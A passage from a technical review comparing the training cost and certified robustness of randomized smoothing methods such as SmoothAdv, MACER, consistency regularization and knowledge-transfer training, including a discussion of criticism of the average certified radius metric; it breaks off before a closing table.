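Based on the number of passes through the network, consistency regularization should take twice as long as Gaussian augmentation, and two teams measured almost exactly that. Published times for the other methods vary widely. On CIFAR-10, training took from 5 to 63 times as long as Gaussian augmentation for SmoothAdv and from 3 to 47 times as long for MACER, although the teams trained a 110-layer network on the same 50,000 images.

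### Four sets of measurements

Zhai and colleagues and Jeong and Shin both published timings in 2020. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, timed the training of base classifiers for ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, measured how much existing methods slow training down before proposing a faster one. The table gives hours per CIFAR-10 run on one GPU, with the slowdown factor in brackets:

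| Study | GPU | Baseline | Consistency | SmoothAdv | MACER | SmoothMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | P100 | Gaussian augmentation, 1.31 | – | 82.92 (63×) | 61.60 (47×) | – |
| Jeong and Shin | TITAN X (Pascal) | Gaussian augmentation, 4.6 | 8.7 (1.9×) | 23.1 (5.0×) | 14.1 (3.1×) | – |
| Horváth and colleagues | RTX 2080 Ti | Gaussian augmentation, 1.74 | 3.31 (1.9×) | 102.96 (59×) or 27.5 (16×) | – | – |
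| Vaishnavi and colleagues | Titan V | Standard training, about 3.8 | – | about 176 (46.20×) | about 80 (20.86×) | 18.98 (4.97×) |

Zhai and colleagues timed networks for σ = 0.25, with 440 epochs for MACER and 150 for the other two methods. Jeong and Shin timed σ = 0.5 and trained their own CIFAR-10 models for 150 epochs. Vaishnavi and colleagues worked mainly at σ = 0.25. For SmoothAdv and MACER, they published only ratios to standard training time. The approximate hours in their row assume that standard training took 3.8 hours, which is SmoothMix's 18.98 hours divided by its ratio of 4.97. They name a V100 in one place and a Titan V in another, but this matters little because NVIDIA built both cards on the same chip.

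### Predicted and measured slowdowns

Counting all passes equally overestimates the time SmoothAdv takes. In a convolutional layer, a full pass consists of three computations of roughly equal size: the forward computation, the gradient with respect to the layer's input, and the gradient with respect to its weights. The attack needs only the first two. If the program skips the weight gradients, an attack pass takes about two thirds of the compute of a full pass, and SmoothAdv takes the equivalent of

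(⅔ · T + 1) · m

full passes per image. With T = 10 attack steps and m = 8 noise samples this is 61, not 88, and with m = 2 it is 15, not 22.

The next table compares this prediction with the measurements. It also accounts for the number of epochs, so a method trained for 440 epochs gets a factor of 440/150 relative to a baseline trained for 150.

| Method | Study | Setting | Predicted | Measured |
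|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Jeong and Shin | m = 2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Consistency | Horváth and colleagues | m = 2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| SmoothAdv | Zhai and colleagues | T = 10, m = 8 | 61 | 63 |
| SmoothAdv | Horváth and colleagues | T = 10, m = 8 (inferred) | 61 | 59 |
| SmoothAdv | Horváth and colleagues | T = 10, m = 2 (inferred) | 15 | 16 |
| SmoothAdv | Vaishnavi and colleagues | T = 10, m = 8, 150 epochs against 200 | 46 | 46 |
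| SmoothAdv | Jeong and Shin | T = 10, m = 2 | 15 | 5.0 |
| MACER | Zhai and colleagues | m = 16, 150 epochs against 150 | 16 | 16 |
| MACER | Zhai and colleagues | m = 16, 440 epochs against 150 | 47 | 47 |
| MACER | Vaishnavi and colleagues | m = 16, 440 epochs against 200 | 35 | 21 |
| MACER | Jeong and Shin | m = 16, 440 epochs against 150 (assumed) | 47 | 3.1 |
| SmoothMix | Vaishnavi and colleagues | T = 4, m = 2, 150 epochs against 200 | 7 | 5.0 |

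This table relies on two assumptions. The first, inferred from the training times, is that Horváth and colleagues used eight samples in their slower run and two in their faster one. The slower run took 3.7 times as long, close to the expected factor of 4, and both times fit the formula with these settings. The second is that Vaishnavi and colleagues used a baseline of 200 epochs, which is the schedule they list for Gaussian augmentation. Their standard training may have used a different schedule.

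Except for Jeong and Shin's figure, the SmoothAdv measurements are within a few percent of the prediction, so their range from 16 to 63 comes from differences in the number of noise samples and epochs.

### The choice of SmoothAdv setting

SmoothAdv's training time is proportional to m, so a published time depends on which of its many settings was run. Salman and colleagues released their trained networks, and later teams compared their own methods with the best one at each noise level, but they did not always pick the same one. At σ = 0.25, Zhai and colleagues chose a model with T = 10 and m = 8, while the *Supplementary Material* to Jeong and Shin's paper lists one with T = 10 and m = 4 as the best. Zhai and colleagues measured 83 hours for their chosen model on a P100, where the model with m = 4 should take about 40 hours. MACER's time of 61.6 hours is therefore shorter than that of the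 m = 8 model but longer than the estimate for the m = 4 model.

At σ = 0.5, both papers chose m = 2. In the MACER paper's appendix, however, Zhai and colleagues list 82.92 hours for SmoothAdv at σ = 0.5, the same as at σ = 0.25, so they probably reused the time of the eight-sample run. By the formula, the two-sample model should take about 20 hours on their card. Jeong and Shin measured 23.1 hours at this setting, and the faster run of Horváth and colleagues took 27.5. MACER took 21.00 hours with a 150-epoch schedule, so the fourfold speedup that Zhai and colleagues report for it probably does not hold at σ = 0.5.

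Jeong and Shin also evaluated a fixed SmoothAdv configuration with eight samples at every noise level. At σ = 0.5, this configuration needs four times as many passes as the model they timed and has a lower ACR (0.689 against 0.717). If they had timed it instead, they would have reported a much larger slowdown.

### Epochs and the choice of baseline

Zhai and colleagues report 31.4 seconds per epoch for Gaussian augmentation and 504.0 seconds for MACER, which uses 16 noise samples and takes 16.05 times as long per epoch. MACER also trains for almost three times as many epochs (440 instead of 150), so its total training time is about 47 times as long.

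The baseline's training schedule also affects the slowdown factor. Vaishnavi and colleagues trained their Gaussian networks for 200 epochs, a third longer than the other teams, which lowers each of their slowdown factors by a quarter. With a 150-epoch baseline, their factor for SmoothAdv would be about 62 instead of 46, almost the same as Zhai and colleagues' 63.

These schedules are conventions, and the networks may not need exactly that many epochs. Vaishnavi and colleagues retrained SmoothMix with their own schedule of 200 epochs and smaller batches. The ACR of the 110-layer network rose from 0.550 to 0.559, with a third more passes over the training data.

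Using Gaussian augmentation instead of standard training as the baseline changes the slowdown factors, but the effect is small compared with the spread from 5 to 63. Both take one pass per image, but Vaishnavi and colleagues report 4.80 hours for Gaussian augmentation, about a quarter more than the 3.8 hours implied for standard training. Against the Gaussian run, their slowdown factors would be 37 for SmoothAdv, 17 for MACER and 4.0 for SmoothMix.

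### A slow baseline in Jeong and Shin's timings

Jeong and Shin's factor of 5.0 for SmoothAdv is a third of the predicted 15. The setting cannot explain the gap, because the prediction already accounts for the two-sample model they timed. Their 23.1 hours for SmoothAdv is also close to the 20 hours expected on the P100.

Their baseline of 4.6 hours for Gaussian augmentation is the unusual figure. It is 3.5 times as long as the time Zhai and colleagues measured with the same network and number of epochs. The GPU can hardly explain the difference, because the TITAN X (Pascal) and the P100 are from the same 2016 generation and have similar peak speeds.

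Slow image loading probably did not inflate the baseline's time. Consistency regularization loads each image once and runs two noisy copies of it through the network, so if loading had dominated, the second copy would have added little time. Instead it added 4.1 hours to the baseline's 4.6, so nearly all of the baseline's time must have gone into work that grows with the number of copies. At that speed, the SmoothAdv run would have taken more than 60 hours.

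SmoothAdv therefore ran about three times as fast per pass as Gaussian augmentation in the same study. Jeong and Shin trained each baseline with its official code, so the programs may differ in efficiency, but they published nothing that identifies the cause.

Jeong and Shin's slow baseline probably made their own method, consistency regularization, look worse than it is. They report that it trains 2.7 times as fast as SmoothAdv (8.7 hours against 23.1), while Horváth and colleagues' timings give ratios of 8 and 31, depending on the SmoothAdv run. In both studies, consistency regularization takes 1.9 times as long as Gaussian augmentation, because Jeong and Shin's times for the two methods are slow by the same factor.

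### MACER's threefold slowdown

Jeong and Shin's MACER run took 14.1 hours, only three times as long as their baseline, partly because that baseline was slow. The run took about 11 times as long as Zhai and colleagues' 1.31-hour baseline, still far less than the factor of 47.

The total of 14.1 hours is itself not enough time for even the short schedule of 150 epochs with 16 samples, which takes 2,400 passes per image. Zhai and colleagues needed 61.6 hours on a similar card for 7,040 passes per image, and at that speed 14.1 hours is enough for about 1,600.

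Jeong and Shin do not state how many epochs or noise samples the timed run used. A run with four samples and 440 epochs would need 1,760 passes, which would fit the reported time fairly well, but there is no sign that they changed the number of samples. The ACR they print next to the time doesn't help identify the settings, because it equals the one they measured on the released MACER network, which Zhai and colleagues had trained. The threefold figure remains unexplained and is a poor guide to how long MACER takes to train at its published settings.

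Vaishnavi and colleagues measured a factor of 21, which is also below the prediction, though by much less. Batch size may explain the gap. They trained the Gaussian baseline on 128 images at a time and MACER on 1,024 inputs at a time (64 images with 16 noisy copies each). If the smaller batch left part of the GPU idle, the baseline used the GPU less efficiently than MACER did, which would shrink the ratio.

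### Network architecture and hardware

Vaishnavi and colleagues timed SmoothMix and Gaussian augmentation on three more network designs, which allows a comparison where the machine stays the same and only the network changes. By the formula, SmoothMix should take 7 times as long as Gaussian augmentation on all of them:

| Network | Gaussian augmentation (hours) | SmoothMix (hours) | Slowdown factor |
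|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 4.80 | 18.98 | 4.0 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 3.05 | 15.39 | 5.0 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 4.55 | 45.21 | 9.9 |
| DLA | 3.08 | 35.60 | 11.6 |

The slowdown nearly triples from the first row to the last. A partly idle GPU could explain the two low values. ResNet-110 spreads 1.7 million weights over 110 layers, so each layer has little to compute, and the GPU is better used when it has more inputs to process. Idle capacity cannot explain the two high values, which exceed even the factor of 9 obtained by counting every attack pass in full. A published slowdown factor therefore describes one method on one network, and applying it to another network can put the estimate off by a factor of two or more.

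Most of the published comparisons also use ResNet-110. On a wider network, the many-pass methods are likely to take relatively longer than in the CIFAR-10 literature.

These runs were fastest on the P100, the oldest of the three GPUs. SmoothAdv with eight samples took 83 hours on the P100, 103 hours on the RTX 2080 Ti and about 176 hours on the Titan V. Gaussian augmentation took 31 seconds per epoch on the P100 and 86 seconds on the Titan V. The software, the batch size and the rest of the machine evidently mattered more than the GPU model.

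All of these cards came out between 2016 and 2018, and the timings date from 2020 to 2022, so the hours will not match those on a current GPU. The slowdown factors may change as well. Training a small network on one copy of each image leaves more of a newer, more parallel GPU idle, and methods that run many copies at once can use that idle capacity. SmoothAdv can use only some of it, because its attack steps must run one after another.

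### ImageNet

Only Zhai and colleagues measured ImageNet, at σ = 0.25 on four P100 cards:

| Method | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Hours | Slowdown per epoch | Slowdown in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 2,154.5 | 90 | 53.86 | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothAdv (T = 2, m = 1) | 7,723.8 | 90 | 193.10 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| MACER (m = 2) | 3,537.1 | 120 | 117.90 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

With four cards, the three runs took about 215, 772 and 472 GPU-hours.

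MACER processes two copies of each image but takes only 1.6 times as long per epoch as Gaussian training, probably because the time spent reading, decoding and cropping full-size photographs does not double with the second copy. If the difference between the two epochs, about 1,380 seconds, is the time needed to process one copy of the dataset, then about 770 seconds of the Gaussian epoch, more than a third, go to other work.

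This makes the SmoothAdv time harder to explain. With 770 seconds of fixed work and three full passes, an epoch should take about 4,900 seconds, and less if the program skips the weight gradients during the attack. Zhai and colleagues measured 7,724 seconds, enough for five full passes. Some of the excess may come from the code for the DDN attack, but its arithmetic is small next to a pass through a 50-layer network.

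The excess time accounts for most of MACER's reported saving on ImageNet. At 4,900 seconds per epoch, SmoothAdv would take 123 hours, and MACER's saving would fall from 39% to about 4%. Zhai and colleagues timed the official code as a user would have run it in 2020, and the SmoothAdv algorithm itself may need less time.

### Memory

Training times don't reflect how much memory a method needs, which can determine whether it can run on a given GPU. In their CIFAR-10 runs, Jeong and Shin recorded peak memory of 2.9 GB for both Gaussian augmentation and consistency regularization, 3.0 GB for SmoothAdv and 9.4 GB for MACER.

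MACER's memory use is consistent with its batch size. Gaussian augmentation processes 256 inputs at a time, and MACER processes 1,024. If memory is a fixed amount plus a constant amount per input, these two measurements give 0.7 GB of fixed memory and about 8.5 MB per input. They also suggest that the timed MACER run used 16 copies of each of 64 images, as Zhai and colleagues did, although four copies of each of 256 images would use the same amount of memory.

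The estimate is too high for the other two methods, consistency regularization and two-sample SmoothAdv. Two copies of 256 images should need about 5 GB, but both methods stayed at about 3 GB. The programs probably divide each batch into smaller groups of images, so that the card never holds more than 256 inputs at once. Eight copies of 256 images would need about 18 GB if processed together, more than the 12 GB on the card that Jeong and Shin used, but they would fit if processed in groups of 32 images.

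MACER could reduce its memory use in the same way, by processing fewer images in each group, or by using fewer noise samples at some loss of robustness. Its loss depends on the average over all 16 copies of an image, so the backward computation for each copy needs that average first. Without a second forward computation, the program therefore cannot process the copies one at a time and discard the intermediate results, as it could for an average of separate losses.

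### The cost of searching for settings

The published hours are also for a single run, with settings that had already been found. The supplement describes a grid search for the best SmoothAdv models. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues considered two attack methods, five step counts, four attack radii and four noise-sample counts at each of four noise levels, which makes up to 640 combinations. How many they trained is less certain, though Zhai and colleagues put the number of released models at "hundreds."

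A run in the full grid takes the equivalent of about 19 passes per image per epoch on average, so the 160 combinations at one noise level would take as much compute as 3,000 runs of Gaussian augmentation. On the P100 that Zhai and colleagues used, that is about 3,900 hours, or more than five months. All four noise levels would take almost two years on one card, but the runs are independent and can be split across many cards.

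MACER also needed a hyperparameter search. Zhai and colleagues varied the number of noise samples, the weight λ of the robustness loss, the cutoff γ and the softmax factor β, one at a time. Their appendix lists 24 settings at each of two noise levels, σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5. Based on the number of passes and the measured 61.6 hours per full run, the search took an estimated 1,300 hours at each noise level, twenty times the training time they report. Some of these runs were meant to show how the method behaves, and a practitioner could have stopped the search earlier.

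For consistency regularization, λ is the main setting to tune. Training with three values of λ at one noise level takes 26 hours on Jeong and Shin's GPU, only slightly more than one SmoothAdv run at the setting they timed. SmoothMix is also easy to configure, at least in hindsight. Vaishnavi and colleagues list CIFAR-10 settings that use four attack steps, two noise samples and the same loss weight at every noise level. Only the step length changes, from 0.5 to 1.0 to 2.0 as σ doubles.

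Copying published settings avoids the search for good settings only if they suit the new network. SmoothAdv's best settings for a 110-layer network did not carry over to smaller networks.

Retraining and ensembles also multiply training time. Vaishnavi and colleagues note that companies regularly replace their networks as new designs and data arrive. Training the three newer networks in their comparison with SmoothMix took 96 hours in total. Horváth and colleagues combine ten 110-layer networks, or as many as 50 smaller ones, each trained from a different random start. By their timings, training ten networks with consistency regularization takes 33 hours, while a single network in their slower SmoothAdv run takes about 103 hours. Ten such SmoothAdv networks would take about 1,030 hours, or six weeks on one card.

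## Certified robustness gained for the extra compute

On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, Gaussian augmentation reaches an average certified radius (ACR) of 0.525, and methods that take 2 to 88 times as many passes reach between 0.689 and 0.726. Jeong and Shin certified all of these networks with the same procedure on all 10,000 test images, so their results are the best starting point for judging how much robustness the extra passes add.

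### One test set at σ = 0.5

The table gives certified accuracy in percent. The second column counts passes over the whole training run, relative to Gaussian augmentation.

| Method | Passes | ACR | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 1 | 0.525 | 65.7 | 42.8 | 22.0 | 3.9 |
| Consistency regularization (λ = 10) | 2 | 0.720 | 64.3 | 50.6 | 36.2 | 16.1 |
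| MACER | 47 | 0.691 | 64.2 | 49.9 | 34.8 | 12.6 |
| SmoothAdv, fixed setting (m = 8) | 88 | 0.689 | 64.4 | 49.0 | 33.6 | 14.0 |
| SmoothAdv, best setting (m = 2) | 22 | 0.717 | 53.1 | 44.9 | 37.2 | 24.0 |
| SmoothAdv, best setting, with consistency | 22 | 0.726 | 52.3 | 45.1 | 37.8 | 25.2 |

Consistency regularization raises the ACR by 0.195 with one extra pass per image, while the best SmoothAdv setting raises it by 0.192 with 21 extra passes.

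The two networks' certified accuracy curves nevertheless cross between radius 0.75 and 1.0. Below the crossing, consistency regularization certifies more images, and its ordinary accuracy is 11 points higher. Above it, SmoothAdv certifies more images, 1.5 times as many at radius 1.75. Consistency regularization, which also trains faster, is therefore better for someone who needs protection only against small changes.

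Consistency regularization can make part of the same trade of ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy without extra passes. At σ = 0.25, doubling λ from 10 to 20 lowered ordinary accuracy from 77.8% to 75.8% and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 43.8% to 46.7%.

The size of the network matters less than the training method. Jeong and Shin also trained a 20-layer network at σ = 0.5. Its ACR was 0.524 with Gaussian augmentation, almost the same as for 110 layers, and 0.686 with consistency regularization. A pass through 20 layers takes roughly a sixth of the compute of a pass through 110, so consistency regularization on the small network reaches a much higher ACR than Gaussian augmentation on the large one with about a third of the compute. Ordinary accuracy falls to 60.5%.

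### Where SmoothAdv still leads

At σ = 1.0, SmoothAdv keeps a clear lead on both datasets. On ImageNet its ACR is 1.040, compared with 0.982 for consistency regularization and 0.875 for Gaussian augmentation. At radius 2.5 it certifies 25% of images and consistency regularization certifies 21%, a difference of 20 of the 500 test images. Each percentage has a standard error of about two points. Both methods take two passes per image here, so the lead comes from the attack, not from extra passes.

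On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, the additional passes do improve robustness. Consistency regularization reaches an average certified radius of 0.756, the best SmoothAdv model 0.785, and SmoothAdv with the consistency penalty 0.816. The combination gains 8% over consistency regularization alone but uses eleven times as many passes. It outperforms plain SmoothAdv only at large radii. At radius 2.25 it certifies 17.3% of images, compared with 14.9% for SmoothAdv, but its ordinary accuracy is lower, at 41.7% compared with 45.6%.

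### MACER's two scores

At σ = 0.25, Zhai and colleagues measured an ACR of 0.556 for MACER on 500 consecutive test images, and Jeong and Shin measured 0.531 for it on the full test set.

A gap of this size is ordinary sampling error. At σ = 0.25, about a fifth of the images have a certified radius of zero, and many others come close to the maximum of 0.95. The certified accuracies imply that the radius has a standard deviation of about 0.39, so the average over 500 images has a standard error of about 0.017. The gap of 0.025 is about 1.5 standard errors.

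It was still enough to reverse the order of MACER and SmoothAdv. Zhai and colleagues also reused published numbers for the baselines where available, so the scores may come from different images, in which case sampling error would not cancel out in the comparison.

### The case against ACR

Sun, Mao and colleagues argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (ICML 2025) that researchers should stop using average certified radius (ACR). They surveyed 13 smoothing papers published at leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of these customized the network and claimed state-of-the-art results, and seven of the ten based the claim on ACR even though their certified accuracy was not higher at every radius.

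The proof uses a classifier that gives every image the same label. For the images it gets right, only the number of noisy copies used in certification limits the certified radius, so with enough copies the ACR exceeds any chosen number. The result matters little in practice on CIFAR-10. With the usual 100,000 copies, such a classifier has an ACR of 0.19 at σ = 0.5, and it would need about 10⁴⁷ copies to match the 0.720 of consistency regularization.

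With two classes the problem appears at ordinary sample sizes. Sun and colleagues compare the same-label classifier with one that is correct on 90% of the noisy copies of every image, on a balanced two-class dataset at σ = 1:

| Noisy copies per image in certification | ACR, same label for every image | ACR, 90% of copies correct on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
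| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers by average certified radius (ACR) reverses twice as the number of noisy copies increases. Beyond 200 copies, the classifier that gives every image the same label stays ahead. At 100,000 copies its ACR is about 1.9, compared with 1.3 for the other classifier, although it misclassifies half the images and the other misclassifies none.

This happens because the radius formula is steep near pA = 1. At σ = 1, raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7 to an image's radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. An improvement that leaves pA below 0.5 adds nothing. Sun and colleagues note that this steepness does not make the step from 0.99 to 0.999 easier. But it does let a training method raise its ACR by concentrating on images the network already handles well.

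Whether the ACR should give more weight to larger radii depends on the use. A classifier that withstands larger changes to an image is more robust. But against an attacker who can change an image by at most 0.5, a radius of 3.0 protects no better than a radius of 0.5, even though the ACR counts it six times as much.

### Easy and hard images

To see whether existing methods behave this way, Sun and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 images into easy ones, with pA above 0.5, and hard ones, with pA below 0.5. Here pA is the share of noisy copies that the network classifies correctly. For networks trained at σ = 0.5 they measured the average length of the gradient that each group produces, as an indication of how much it influences the weights:

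| Method | ACR | Gradient length, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Consistency regularization | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| SmoothMix | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| CAT-RS | 0.76 | 4.28 |

All four later methods give easy images more relative weight than Gaussian augmentation does, though this relative weight does not rise steadily with the ACR. They also leave more images with pA near 1, and more with pA near 0, than Gaussian augmentation does. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that has a high ACR but never learns certain difficult faces.

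Their finding that every later method sacrifices hard images depends partly on the baseline. They trained Gaussian augmentation with four noisy copies per image, which takes twice as many passes as consistency regularization. Its accuracy at radius 0 was 81.3%, 68.7% and 51.5% at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, higher than any other method in their comparison. The one-copy networks that Jeong and Shin certified reached only 76.6%, 65.7% and 47.2%. MACER beat these networks at σ = 0.25 with 79.5%, and the fixed SmoothAdv setting beat them at σ = 1.0 with 50.2%. The later methods therefore clearly lose accuracy at radius 0 compared with the four-copy baseline, but not consistently compared with the one-copy baseline.

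### Raising ACR by neglecting hard images

Sun and colleagues then tried to reproduce the field's progress by making Gaussian augmentation concentrate on easy images. They changed three things:

- After 60 or 70 of the 150 epochs, the program estimates pA for each training image and permanently discards those below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5. This removed 9% of the images at σ = 0.25, 20% at σ = 0.5 and 42% at σ = 1.0.
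- It then draws the remaining images more often the larger their estimated radius. The estimate uses 16 noisy copies, which limits the extra weight to a factor of about 1.6.
- On noisy copies that the network still classifies correctly, it searches for a noise vector of the same length that causes a mistake, and trains on that. It leaves misclassified copies as they are.

The resulting networks had an ACR of 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844 at the three noise levels, compared with 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS, the best earlier method in the comparison. The first two leads are no larger than chance would produce, since three repeated runs at σ = 0.25 had a standard deviation of 0.002, but the third is too large to be chance. Their ordinary accuracy was 76.6%, 59.3% and 42.0%, five to ten points below Gaussian augmentation with four copies. On ImageNet, a version without the reweighting achieved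 85% to 97% of the best earlier methods' ACR gain over Gaussian augmentation.

This shows that a method can set an ACR record after discarding up to two fifths of its training images. It is weaker evidence that earlier progress was illusory. The third change is a form of adversarial training, and at σ = 0.5 it raised the ACR to 0.701 on its own, more than either of the other two changes did. The networks also certify many more images at large radii, 23.0% at radius 1.75 against 4.8% for Gaussian augmentation. Sun and colleagues write that the field has made progress but object to how researchers have measured it.

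### What to report instead

When the certification procedure is fixed, Sun and colleagues recommend the first of their two measures, which is the best certified accuracy over all noise levels σ at a chosen radius. This removes σ from the comparison, since a user who needs radius 1.0 does not care which noise level provides it.

When the number of noisy copies varies, researchers should publish the distribution of pA over the test images, estimated from a large sample such as 100,000 copies. Anyone can then calculate certified accuracy for a different number of copies without running the network again. For example, certifying radius 0.5 at σ = 1.0 with 100 copies and a 1% error rate requires a pA of at least 0.81. In the network that Sun and colleagues trained, pA exceeds this threshold for 31.6% of images, so the expected certified accuracy with 100 copies is 31.6%.

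By this standard, one network beats another only if it has more images above every value of pA from 0.5 to 1. Few pairs meet this condition. CAT-RS beats SmoothAdv and consistency regularization at σ = 0.25, and it beats SmoothMix and MACER at σ = 1.0. Gaussian augmentation has the most images above every threshold from 0.5 to about 0.65 at all three noise levels, so no later method beats it by this standard. Zhai and colleagues introduced the ACR to rank the pairs that this stricter standard leaves unranked.

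There is no known published rebuttal to the criticism, and papers differ in the metrics they report. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), which appeared after the criticism, still lists the ACR and certified accuracy as two common criteria. *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, which three of the critics wrote, reports certified accuracy separately for each radius.

### Robustness per GPU hour

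Comparisons of training efficiency usually divide a gain in ACR by time. Zhai and colleagues called MACER much more efficient than SmoothAdv because it reached 0.544 on ImageNet in 118 hours, while SmoothAdv reached 0.528 in 193. The discarding step alone can change this ratio considerably. At σ = 1.0, it raised the ACR of Gaussian augmentation by a quarter, from 0.534 to 0.665, for nearly the same GPU time. The training schedule was no longer, and the only added computation was 100 forward computations per image to decide what to discard. Ordinary accuracy fell from 51.5% to 46.8%.

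The recommended measure is more useful. For each radius, the next table lists the best certified accuracy among σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, in percent, on the full CIFAR-10 test set. The first five rows come from Jeong and Shin, and the last three from Sun and colleagues. Both teams certified the same kind of network with 100,000 noisy copies of each image, and their figures for SmoothAdv at σ = 0.25 are identical.

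| Method | Passes | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation, one copy | 1 | 76.6 | 42.8 | 22.0 | 14.0 | 10.0 |
| Consistency regularization | 2 | 77.8 | 58.1 | 36.2 | 22.9 | 16.6 |
| MACER | 47 | 79.5 | 55.8 | 34.8 | 23.4 | 17.4 |
| SmoothAdv | 22–44 | 73.4 | 57.0 | 37.2 | 29.1 | 17.7 |
| SmoothAdv with consistency | 22–44 | 72.9 | 57.5 | 37.8 | 29.9 | 19.5 |
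| Gaussian augmentation, four copies | 4 | 81.3 | 50.0 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 |
| CAT-RS | 24 | 76.3 | 58.8 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 19.3 |
| Easy-image training | up to 17 | 76.6 | 59.3 | 38.9 | 29.0 | 20.6 |

At radius 0.5, the second pass per image adds 15 points of certified accuracy, and methods with more passes add at most little more than one point beyond that. At radius 1.0, the additional passes add at most three points. Longer training helps most at radius 1.5, where SmoothAdv certifies six points more than consistency regularization, though its pass count excludes the search for its settings. At radius 0, Gaussian augmentation with four copies gives the best result. A claim of more robustness per GPU hour therefore means little without a stated radius.

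### Results since 2025 for networks trained from scratch

On CIFAR-10, the easy-image networks are the strongest at large radii among those trained from random weights. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (December 2025) uses the one trained at σ = 1.0 as its expert for large radii and describes it as state of the art there. Sun and colleagues report the number of noise samples, attack steps and epochs used in training, but not the hours. These settings imply at most 1,680, 2,520 and 2,040 passes per image at the three noise levels, fewer than the 3,300 of the best SmoothAdv model at σ = 0.5. The true counts are lower because the attack stops as soon as it succeeds.

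In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) first train a network without labels. It learns to give similar internal representations to two versions of an image that carry the same noise at slightly different strengths, and dissimilar ones to different images. They then fine-tune it with labels on noisy images. Like an ordinary base classifier, the network classifies a noisy image in one forward pass. Averaged over all radii, its certified accuracy was 8.48% higher than that of the older methods, including SmoothAdv, MACER and consistency regularization.

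Lei and colleagues emphasize the savings at inference, which takes 85 times less compute on average than first cleaning each noisy image with a diffusion model. Training probably takes a lot of compute, because the pre-training loss compares two pairs of images. Each original image therefore requires at least four forward computations per step, and fine-tuning adds more. Their ImageNet results kept improving with larger networks and batches, without levelling off, so their gains may reflect more training compute as well as a better method.

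Recent figures are also harder to compare because papers certify their classifiers differently. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* uses 10,000 noisy copies instead of 100,000, which lowers the largest certifiable radius from 3.8σ to about 3.2σ, and evaluates only 100 ImageNet images. Lin and colleagues replace most of the sampling with an analytic approximation of how noise spreads through the network. They report higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing, and certification that is nearly ten times as fast. A better score in a 2026 paper may therefore come from the certification method rather than better training.

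## Reusing robust or pretrained models to cut training time

A robust network that took days to train can shorten the training of the next one. In 2022, Vaishnavi and colleagues introduced Certified Robustness Transfer (CRT), which trains a new network to reproduce the outputs of a robust one. Other teams start from networks pretrained on larger datasets, or use a pretrained model to remove the noise before passing the image to an ordinary classifier.

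### Matching a robust teacher

CRT starts from a base classifier that SmoothAdv, MACER or another smoothing method has already made robust. This network is the teacher, and the new one is the student. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program adds one noise vector at level σ to each image in the batch.
2. It runs the noisy images forward through the teacher, and runs the same noisy images through the student.
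3. For each image, it computes the ℓ2 distance between the two softmax outputs, and then averages these distances over the batch.
4. It updates the student's weights to reduce the average. The teacher's weights stay fixed.

Suppose the teacher gives frog, bird and cat probabilities of 0.70, 0.23 and 0.07 on a noisy image, and the student gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The distance is √(0.10² + 0.07² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.13. The loss does not use the correct label.

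In CRT, the student takes one pass per image, as in Gaussian augmentation, and the teacher adds only a forward computation, which is about a third of a pass if the networks are the same size. The student's training takes the same amount of computation whether the teacher's took 2 passes per image or 88. CRT also has no settings of its own to tune, so any search for settings happens once, for the teacher.

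### Why matching outputs transfers robustness

Like earlier methods, Vaishnavi and colleagues approximate the share of correctly classified noisy copies by the average softmax probability of the correct class. Let s be that probability for the student on one noisy copy and t the probability for the teacher. Because E[t] cannot be negative, subtracting it gives a lower bound:

E[s] ≥ E[s] − E[t] = −E[t − s].

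Shrinking the teacher's lead over the student therefore raises a lower bound on the student's average probability.

This bound is weak. If the teacher averages 0.9 and the student 0.8, it guarantees only that the student's average is at least −0.1, which is true of any classifier. E[t] is also constant while the student trains, so ordinary training on labels would raise the bound just as well. The loss supports a more useful inequality. The two probabilities for one class cannot differ by more than the distance between the complete outputs, so

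E[s] ≥ E[t] − E[distance].

If the teacher averages 0.90 on an image and the average distance is 0.05, the student averages at least 0.85. This bound holds however the teacher was trained, which fits the finding that CRT works with teachers from several training methods.

A certificate also requires the correct class to get more votes than any other class. The argument assumes that the teacher meets this condition, and the student can then meet it too because the loss compares all the class probabilities. If the teacher's and student's outputs differ by a distance d on a noisy copy, the gap between any two classes differs by at most 1.41 · d. The student therefore votes for the same class as the teacher whenever the teacher's lead on that copy is larger than 1.41 · d. On images that the teacher misclassifies, the condition fails and the student learns the same mistake.

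The teacher must also be accurate under noise, and not every certified network is. Vaishnavi and colleagues tried a teacher trained with CROWN-IBP, a method that certifies a network by calculating bounds on its outputs instead of sampling. The teacher's ACR after smoothing was only 0.064, and its student's was 0.065.

### Training times on CIFAR-10

The main experiment used a ResNet-110 trained with SmoothMix as the teacher for three newer network designs at σ = 0.25. The teacher's ACR was 0.550. The table compares the students with the same designs trained directly:

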